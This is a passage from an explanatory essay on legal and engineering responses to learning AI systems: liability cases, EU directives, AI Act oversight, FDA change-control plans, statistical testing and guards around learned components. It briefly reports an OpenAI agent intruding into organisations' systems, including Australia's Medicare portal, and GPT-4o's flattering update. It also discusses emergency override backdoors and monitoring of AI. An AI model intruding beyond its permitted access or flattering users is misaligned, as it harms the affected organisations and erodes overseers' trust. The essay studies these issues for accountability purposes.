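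In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. It plans to make companies report such incidents promptly and to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. It will also consider making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

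OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Everyone involved, including OpenAI, agreed that OpenAI should answer for what its agent did, so the case does not leave a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. OpenAI explained itself and apologized, but whether it had to do more depended on the law.

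### Failures that leave no public record

These three cases left unusually full records. Investigators in Tempe had the power to collect evidence, OpenAI chose to explain its faulty update, and a senator's request led the Australian government to release its emails. Other failures may leave much less complete records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has an entry on the Medicare portal that draws on five reports, which might not exist if OpenAI had not sent its email.

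Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australia plans to make reporting mandatory, which would probably increase the number of known incidents even if agents caused no more of them. A rising count in an incident database can therefore reflect more frequent failures, wider use of the systems, or more reporting by companies.

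To estimate how often failures happen, researchers would also need to know how often systems ran without failing. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would not give a failure rate, because one organisation may have had several incidents, some runs may have had no internet access, and OpenAI had not finished its review.

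The Tempe figures have a similar problem. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but one death per 50,000 trips is not a reliable estimate of the death rate, because people are interested in the route only since someone died there. Even if researchers had chosen it in advance, a single death would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million (95 percent confidence interval).

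Public records also miss most of the failures that somebody prevented. When Uber's safety drivers took over from the software, they could press a button marked "Critical" to flag a potentially hazardous situation. Uber could use those reports to count some of its near misses, but a database built from news stories would not include them. If OpenAI had listened to the testers who thought its update felt wrong, it would have prevented that failure, and the public would probably never have heard of it.

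## What statutes and courts say about responsibility

After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, but only its safety driver faced criminal charges. One reason is that compensation and punishment have different legal requirements, so there may be a responsibility gap in one branch of the law and not in another. A lack of compensation counts as a responsibility gap only if it is due to the machine, since many people get no compensation for accidents that involve no technology, such as a fall on an icy hillside.

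### Fault, defects and guilt

Under fault liability, usually in the form of negligence, someone who carelessly causes harm must pay for it. Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product, in many cases even if it was careful. Criminal guilt exposes a person or company to punishment. The details vary by country, but the requirements are roughly as follows:

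| | Control | Foresight | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant could have taken reasonable precautions | A careful person would have foreseen harm of that general kind | The claimant has to show carelessness, causation and loss |
| Product liability | The defendant made or supplied the product | Often unnecessary, though many countries excuse defects that nobody could have discovered | The claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link |
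| Criminal guilt | The defendant acted, or failed to act despite a duty to do so | Usually intention, knowledge or awareness of a risk, but serious carelessness is enough for some offences | The prosecution has to meet a very high standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Matthias argues that people cannot justly be held responsible for what they could not control or predict. This argument applies best to negligence and criminal guilt. Even in negligence, a defendant only has to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, such as long waits for an elevator. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by refusing to test its product, because courts consider what a careful manufacturer would have found out.

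### Blaming the machine

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a company tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel.

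Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Air Canada said it would comply.

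The Air Canada case is weak authority on systems that learn, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Since the claim was for negligence, an airline with good evidence that it had tested its chatbot might have a stronger defence, and the customer might then bear the loss.

California has since blocked a similar defence by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

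The law firm Baker Botts describes this ban as narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. AB 316 does not create a new kind of claim, so a claimant who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her loss.

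California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping responsibility by blaming the machine, but it doesn't guarantee that any person or company will be liable. Suppose Matthias's robot pet knocked over a child in California. The manufacturer could not use the fact that the pet had taught itself to gallop as a defense. It could still argue that no careful company would have foreseen this, which is close to Matthias's own argument. The child's family would have a stronger case if they found test records in which the pet had changed its gait to save power.

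### The EU's new product liability law

Product liability goes further, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

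EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Injured people will sue under those national laws. If a country misses the deadline, they generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Article 3 prevents countries from making their rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive permits it. National laws will therefore differ mainly on the few points the directive leaves open, such as how courts calculate compensation.

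Article 4 defines software as a product. The European Union's recitals, which explain the articles but do not create separate rules, include AI systems in this definition, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

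Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. This rule differs from the view of Matthias, who thought that a manual could transfer responsibility to the user.

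The directive also defines "manufacturer's control" much more broadly than engineering defines control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or approves a component, update or modification, or if it is merely able to send updates. It need not be able to predict what the product will do. By this definition, OpenAI controlled GPT-4o throughout the episode of flattery, even though it could not fully explain the model's behaviour.

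A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Control matters because Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of safety updates that the manufacturer could have supplied. The recitals explicitly include machine-learning algorithms. If learning changes a product substantially, the product counts as newly released at that moment, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again.

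### Proving a defect in an opaque system

Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, which may be hard if only the manufacturer has the relevant records. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complicated evidence in an understandable form, and it can take steps to protect trade secrets.

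Disclosure may not be enough if nobody can interpret the model. Article 10 therefore has a further presumption for when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but may struggle if its own engineers don't understand the model. The presumption will help most in countries where courts normally require a high degree of probability, and less where they already accept whatever is more likely than not.

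A manufacturer can also use the development-risk defence, which Izquierdo Grau, in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls one of the pillars of product liability law. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The recitals set the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so showing that the company's own engineers were unaware of the problem is not enough.

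If the defence succeeds, a person harmed by a defective product may have no claim to compensation under the directive. This is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's gap, and governments can narrow it. Article 18 lets countries keep existing rules that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive. They may also exclude it for particular types of product if this serves the public interest. Article 8 lets them use compensation funds for victims who cannot recover from anyone.

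### A home robot with a dangerous habit

Suppose a family buys a robot in 2027 that tidies the house and learns from their ratings. They rate it highly when it finishes quickly. After eight months it has learned to leave full laundry baskets on the stairs and collect them on its next trip. A visiting neighbour falls over one and breaks her hip.

The directive covers her injury and the resulting loss of earnings. She can claim from the manufacturer, and also from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A court would probably find the robot defective, since people are entitled to expect that a household robot will not block the stairs. She could ask for the robot's records and for similar complaints from other customers. If the records contained only numerical weights that no expert could interpret, the complaints might still show that a defect was likely enough for the court to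 presume one.

The manufacturer could point out that the robot did not behave this way when it left the factory. This defense would probably fail, because the manufacturer supplied the learning software and can still update it.

The development-risk defence is more promising, but it may depend on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is that the robot learned to leave baskets on stairs, perhaps nobody could have discovered it in advance. But if the defect is that the robot can learn to save time in ways that endanger people, the problem has been known since at least 2004, when Matthias described a robot pet with a similar fault. The directive does not specify how broadly to describe a defect, although the recital on unexpected behaviour supports the broader description. Under the narrower description, the defence could excuse almost anything a machine learns after sale.

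Under Article 13, the manufacturer would owe the neighbour the same amount even if the family had seen the baskets and done nothing. But if a family member had fallen after neglecting to install a safety update, the court could reduce that person's compensation.

### Harms left to national law

Matthias's stranded executive would get nothing under the directive, because he lost only money. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, so the directive would not help Moffatt or an applicant whom a lender's model wrongly rejected.

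In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. This could have helped people claim for financial losses and discrimination where national law already allowed such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

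The withdrawal left existing rights in place. A rejected loan applicant may still have a claim under national laws on discrimination or negligence, or under EU data protection law. But her chances depend on where she lives. French courts, for example, compensate financial losses caused by carelessness more readily than German courts do. She also lacks the help with evidence that the proposal would have given her, and it can be very hard to prove that a lender was careless without seeing its model or tests.

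### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and his car's manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

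According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was traveling at 62 mph and was roughly 150 feet from the SUV. McGee admitted that if he had been watching the road, he could have clearly seen the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

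Tesla knew more about McGee's driving than Uber's managers knew about Vasquez's. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of it. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on ordinary county roads.

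Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the jury decide whether Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. She held that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, of which Tesla owed 33 percent, or about $19.5 million. Tesla's share of Angulo's compensation was $23.1 million, which implies a full amount of $70 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This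 brought the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

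In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and other business groups support Tesla. The victims had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to monitor the driver and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that more automatic braking could have caused other crashes. The argument about braking seems reasonable, but the case against blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads is weaker, since Tesla's manual advised against using it there. However, the victims' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped the driver, McGee, from accelerating.

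Nobody disputed that McGee could have controlled the car, and the jury gave him most of the responsibility. It also held Tesla responsible for design choices made long before the crash, so the case doesn't support the idea that automation leaves nobody responsible for harm. The case also didn't depend on Autopilot doing something that nobody could have foreseen.

Because responsibility was divided, Tesla owed the victims only its own share of the compensation. Under Article 13 of the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability to a victim does not shrink when a third party also caused the harm. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million for the same losses, though a European court might have valued them differently. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages.

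### Human oversight under Article 14

Liability rules mostly apply after someone gets hurt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are generally high-risk, so the lender's model would be covered. The design must enable overseers, as far as appropriate, to:

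- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These requirements cover both of ISO/IEC's conditions, since people must be able to observe the system and make it carry out their instructions. The AI Act also requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines do not compensate anyone. The limits are lower for small companies.

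An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues with personnel and banking professionals suggests that oversight may be ineffective even when it meets every item on the list. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. A regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight works in real use, a much stricter rule than requiring a stop button and a training course.

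Baum and colleagues point out that the models of oversight behind Article 14 assume identifiable moments when a person can intervene, which are rare with their secretary agent. They argue that setting the agent's limits in advance could also count as oversight under Article 14, but courts have not yet settled this.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

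The delay may also affect claims for compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Someone injured in early 2027 by a high-risk system that nobody could stop could not use Article 14 for this presumption, but could still try to prove the defect in other ways.

### Does liability reward companies for giving up control?

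If companies are liable only for what they control, they may save money by controlling less. Suppose the home robot's manufacturer can maintain an update channel for €20 per robot and use it to correct dangerous habits. Each robot causes €30 of harm on average with the channel and €100 without it. Keeping the channel therefore reduces the total cost, including harm, from €100 to €50 per robot. But if the manufacturer is liable for harm only while it can send updates, it pays €50 with the channel and nothing without it.

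Strict liability, which does not depend on fault or on this kind of control, would remove the reward for giving up control. The manufacturer would pay €100 without the channel and €50 with it, so it would keep the channel. In practice, it might expect to pay for only some of the harm after giving up control. If it expected to pay for less than half, removing the channel would still save money.

For physical injuries, the EU directive removes much of the legal advantage a manufacturer gains by giving up control of a robot after the sale. A manufacturer that installs learning software has supplied it, so it probably cannot escape liability by arguing that the robot learned the harmful behaviour later. A court might also consider a learning robot defective because nobody could correct it. But giving up the ability to update the robot still has advantages for the manufacturer. The directive does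 not require updates, and it does not make manufacturers liable for failing to provide updates they have no means of supplying. A manufacturer that keeps control may also lose the development-risk defence if scientists discover the defect years after the sale.

Companies may have a similar incentive to keep fewer records, since records can become evidence against them. Tesla's data on McGee's strikeouts, for example, helped the victims argue that the company had known about his misuse. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but this presumption does not apply where no law requires logs.

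Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, argues that courts may tolerate some inaccuracy in machine learning that they would not accept in software with explicit rules. If so, a manufacturer could be held to a lower standard for choosing the method that is harder to understand. Lerch was writing about the directive's 2022 draft. The final version still bases defectiveness on the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court could reasonably decide that the neighbour deserves the same protection from both kinds of robot.

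Strict liability can also discourage useful products. The Chamber warns that the Tesla verdict will make companies abandon safety features. Suppose a driving feature prevents ten crashes and causes one. The manufacturer pays for the crash it causes, but the ten it prevents don't reduce its liability, so it may drop the feature unless buyers will pay enough for it. This is a stronger reason to set damages carefully and compare a feature's risks with its benefits than to excuse a manufacturer that could have made the feature safer at little cost.

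Strict liability affects a company's choices only if it covers the harm, victims can identify the cause, and the company can afford to pay them. Under the EU directive, for example, a lender that gave up the ability to inspect and correct its model would owe nothing to applicants the model wrongly rejected, because the directive does not cover that harm.

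## What certifiers and engineers require before they trust a learning system

Liability law largely lets companies give up control of a product and pay for the consequences, while certifiers can demand control before anyone gets hurt. They examine a product and state, often in a certificate, that it meets given requirements. But they can examine a product only as it is at the time, and a learning system may later behave very differently.

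### The precondition argument

This difficulty lies behind the claim that no scheme of assurance can work without control. The argument has five steps:

1. The evidence for a certificate comes from a particular version of the system.
2. Autonomous learning can turn that version into one that behaves differently.
3. The evidence still supports the certificate only if the differences don't affect what the certificate claims.
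4. Somebody must therefore be able to detect the changes that matter and reverse them.
5. Detecting changes requires observing the system, and reversing them requires instructing it, so nobody can assure a system that is not controllable.

The fourth step leaves out the possibility that people may know beforehand that no harmful change will happen. If the lender's credit model never retrains, there is no learning to detect or reverse. Many trusted products also have no controls at the moment of use. Nobody can interrupt an airbag once it starts to inflate, but engineers understand how it works and have tested it thoroughly.

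Even an airbag can change after engineers have tested it. In tens of millions of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata, the propellant could deteriorate in heat and humidity, and some burst and killed people. Carmakers had to recall the airbags, which is a slow way to detect and reverse a change.

The weak version of the argument claims that control can make up for missing knowledge, so the less people know about what a system will do, the more they need to be able to notice and correct its faults. The strong version claims that nobody can assure a system without being able to control it, but reliable airbags are a counterexample.

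To illustrate the weak version, suppose one in fifty of the lender's weekly updates makes the model worse, about one a year, and each bad update goes unnoticed for ten weeks. The lender then installs a monitoring program that catches nine in ten bad updates within a week and restores the earlier model. A bad update now lasts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 weeks on average. The lender has more reason for confidence, although it still knows no more about why updates go wrong.

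But the lender needs evidence that the monitor catches nine in ten bad updates. If it has never tried the monitor on deliberately bad updates, its claim about the monitor is as unsupported as the claim about the model that it replaced. The lender also needs to test the earlier model before restoring it, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The ISO/IEC specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is only one way to assure a system. It covers how to test whether controls work and has separate requirements for systems that continue to learn. It is mainly guidance for designers and users, so a company that follows it has not shown that its system is safe.

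### Controllable AI

*Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) takes the weak version further and proposes that engineers treat no AI system as trustworthy. It recommends installing ways to detect malfunctions and regain control, or at least to remove the AI component. This is an alternative to "trustworthy AI", in which public bodies list qualities a system should have, such as safety, transparency and fairness. Kieseberg and colleagues think that real systems cannot meet all these requirements, and that competing companies will not choose a weaker model just because it is easier to explain.

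Their argument draws on computer security, where experts often test a system by attacking it. If the system learns from its inputs, the attack may damage it, and the system may change after the test. Checking the code is not enough either, because the trained model may contain a bias or a hidden way to manipulate it even if the code is faultless.

Kieseberg and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a loss of control. A sanity check rejects results that cannot be right, such as a diagnosis of testicular cancer in a woman. A second model, trained on different data, can provide a range of plausible answers to compare with the first model's. If a check fails, a fixed rule can override the decision, or a fail-safe can reset the model or shut it down.

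Sanity checks are better at catching absurd errors than plausible ones. If the system misses a breast tumour, "no cancer" looks like an ordinary result. The second model might find the tumour, but only if it doesn't have the same blind spot. *Controllable AI* is an editorial meant to start a discussion, and it contains no experiments on how often these techniques work.

Kieseberg and colleagues treat explanation as one of several tools for detecting a loss of control, not as a requirement. They would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in detecting cancer for an explainable system. If the detection rate fell by that much, doctors would miss 100 more cases among 1,000 people with cancer, so their choice is easy to defend. They also point out that human drivers often cannot explain why they overlooked a car.

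The case for giving explanation a lower priority is weaker in lending. A rejected applicant needs a reason so that she can contest the decision, whether or not that reason helps the lender control its model. Kieseberg and colleagues want companies to record which decisions an AI made and what data it had used at the time, but these records alone would not tell her why she was rejected.

### The security cost of an emergency override

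An attacker could use the same mechanism that lets operators take control of a system in an emergency. Kieseberg and colleagues acknowledge that most security researchers would consider an emergency backdoor a weakness. They discuss backdoors that shut an AI down completely, mainly for military systems that strengthen their own defences and might otherwise lock out their operators along with their enemies.

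Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots and can override all of them with one secret code. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of a serious software fault, which would cost £10 million without the override and £1 million with it, so the override saves an average of £180,000 a year. But if there is also a 3 percent chance each year that someone steals the code and does £8 million of damage by steering the robots into traffic, the override adds an average cost of £240,000 a year.

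The company could limit the override so that it only makes the robots pull over and stop. If a thief could then do only £1 million of damage, the average cost of theft would fall to £30,000 a year, and the override would be worth having. But the company would have less control, since staff could no longer steer a robot out of the way of an ambulance. Stopping a machine can also do harm, because a thief who could stop a ventilator could kill a patient.

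The company could also require two people to approve an override. This makes theft harder but takes longer, and ISO/IEC count time as a cost of control. An assessor therefore has to examine who can use the override, how quickly, and what they can make the system do, which a demonstration that the stop button works would only partly show.

### Approving changes in advance

Overrides deal with changes that have gone wrong, but companies also make many changes deliberately. Waiting for a regulator to review each one can be too slow, as it was for Upstart. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid this delay by approving some planned changes in advance. Congress explicitly authorized this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

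Under this guidance, a manufacturer includes a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

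Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every image. In the original tests, the software found 450 of 500 collapsed lungs, or 90 percent, and wrongly flagged 100 of 1,000 healthy patients.

In this invented case, the FDA has authorised a plan to retrain the model up to four times a year on new X-rays from hospitals. The design of the network and the purpose of the software must stay the same. Each new version must pass three tests on images that the company has kept out of the training data:

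- The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 87 percent.
- The software must wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of healthy patients.
- On images from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for their sickest patients, the detection rate must be no more than three percentage points below the original.

The first update finds 460 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 92 percent. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/500), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is about 89.6 percent. The update wrongly flags 90 healthy patients, which is also an improvement. But it finds only 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs imaged on portable machines, whereas the original found 88.

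The company cannot release this version under the plan, even though it is better overall. It agreed to the limit before it knew the result, so the limit applies even though a difference of eight cases could be due to chance. The company keeps the old version in use, adds more portable X-rays to the training data and tries again. The next version finds 457 of the 500 collapsed lungs, including 89 from portable machines, and again wrongly flags 90 healthy patients.

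This version passes, so the company gives it a new version number, tells hospitals how its performance has changed, and installs it in a few of them first. It keeps the old version ready in case doctors report more missed cases. The company does all this without submitting a new application to the FDA.

The company could still mislead itself by testing too many versions. If 20 versions are each no better than the last, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Limiting developers' access to the test images and replacing the images regularly would reduce this risk.

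Now suppose the company wants to tell hospitals that no radiologist needs to read the images its software doesn't flag. This would change the device's purpose, so the plan would not cover it and the company would need to submit a new application. Advance approval suits a system that gets better at a known task, but it is of little use for open-ended development because nobody can write acceptance tests for a task they have not thought of.

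### Frozen models and planned learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious than the FDA. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are trained before approval and then frozen, and excludes learning in operation. An aircraft manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version as a design change.

A model frozen at approval can still become less reliable as its surroundings change. For example, a camera system that helps pilots find the runway may have learned from pictures of older runway lights, and it could perform worse as airports install new ones. Somebody still has to notice the problem, and correcting it takes longer if each new version needs approval.

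The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Before release, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider decided on beforehand and described in the technical documentation do not count.

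The lender could therefore retrain its model every week without repeating the assessment, if the original documentation covered weekly retraining. How much this limits the lender depends on how precisely the documentation has to describe the changes. "The model will learn to predict default more accurately" would cover almost any change. A more useful description would specify the data, the tests, and how much the refusal rate may change for different groups of applicants.

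The FDA can reject a vague plan, but the AI Act lets providers of most credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves. A lender that builds its own model could write a loose description and then decide that its changes fit within it. A regulator might disagree later, but by then the lender may have refused thousands of people.

The AI Act also treats whoever substantially modifies a high-risk model as its provider, so a lender that buys a model and makes such changes takes on the provider's duties. This makes it harder for the lender to blame the original developer for changes that only the lender controlled. Another rule requires providers to reduce the risk of biased feedback in systems whose outputs may influence their later training data. Such feedback can arise when a lender's model learns only from applicants the lender accepted.

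### How much testing can show

Testing alone is sometimes enough to assure a frozen model in stable surroundings. Suppose an assessor draws 3,000 cases at random from those the model will meet in use, and the model gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The assessor can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, without understanding the model or being able to change it.

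Testing has limits as a basis for trusting a learning system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how quickly the amount of testing needed grows when failures must be extremely rare. For airliners, the standard for catastrophic failures is about one per billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about half.

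If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has an n/(n + m) chance of running another m hours without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Raising the chance to 90 percent would take nine times as long.

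Certifiers still approve airliners because engineers know how the critical systems work and have strong reasons to believe those systems contain no dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this prior confidence makes each hour of testing count for about ten times as much. Engineers can also start with a smaller claim, since few aircraft are in service in the first year. They might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of flight for that year, for which 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's experience then supports the claim for the second year.

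A learned component may not qualify for this reduction, because nobody has comparable reasons to believe it is free of faults. Learning in use makes matters worse, because experience with one version is weaker evidence about the next. If the lender handles 2,000 applications a week, it will retrain the model before it has observed 3,000. It would also have to wait months to find out which borrowers default. It could test each new model on old applications in a few minutes, but it would learn little about how the model handles new kinds of applicant.

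Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing may be adequate for AI systems that pose no immediate danger to life, especially if designers have chosen the training data carefully and added checks. Limiting where a system operates also helps, as driving on a motorway is easier to test than driving through a city. But the car must then detect when it is leaving the motorway and hand over control, so some need for controllability returns. A bus on its own track avoids this problem because the track keeps it off the city streets.

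### Guarding a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to assure a system with a learned component. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers test and analyse the component until they have enough confidence in it. From the dependability perspective, they assume it could do anything and surround it with guards that people understand almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to stay close to the second, though they describe a range of possibilities between the two.

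In an example of the second approach, a learned system flies a drone while a conventional navigation system checks its position and takes over if it leaves a permitted area. Engineers can assure the claim that the drone will stay in the area even if they know nothing about the learned system. This assurance does not cover the risk that the drone will hit someone inside the area.

Self-driving cars are harder to guard. A conventional program can act as the guard by checking whether each planned movement is safe, but it needs the positions of other cars and pedestrians, which in most designs come from a learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the guard can approve a movement that kills them. So engineers cannot show that the car is safe, even if the guard itself has no faults.

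One answer is a guard that needs very little perception. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of automatic emergency braking that uses radar and simple equations. They think engineers can give strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. It does not protect against a car coming from the side. It may also brake suddenly for harmless objects, which can cause a collision from behind. Uber delayed emergency braking in its test cars because it also feared false alarms.

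They therefore suggest placing a second learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The second system detects only an unknown obstacle and changes lanes early, so the emergency brake is not needed. Nobody has to prove that the second system keeps the car safe, because its only job is to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept.

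Engineers who multiply the failure rates of the two learned systems may greatly underestimate how often both fail at once, because some situations are hard for any system. If each system fails in 1 of 10,000 situations and the failures are independent, both will fail in only 1 of 100 million. But if 1 situation in 100,000 is strange enough to make both fail, joint failures will be at least 1,000 times as common. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers cannot feasibly confirm that such failures are independent.

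Guards can also work in systems other than vehicles. The lender could run each application twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and send it to an underwriter if the results differ. This check needs no learned perception. It would miss a model that infers gender from other details, such as occupation, so the lender would still have to compare results across many applicants.

With a guard, engineers therefore need to understand the guard and the dangers it must detect, instead of the learned component. This works well when the danger is a drone crossing a boundary, which a conventional instrument can measure. It works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, nobody can list its dangers in advance without knowing everything people will use it for.

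### Safety cases and remaining uncertainty

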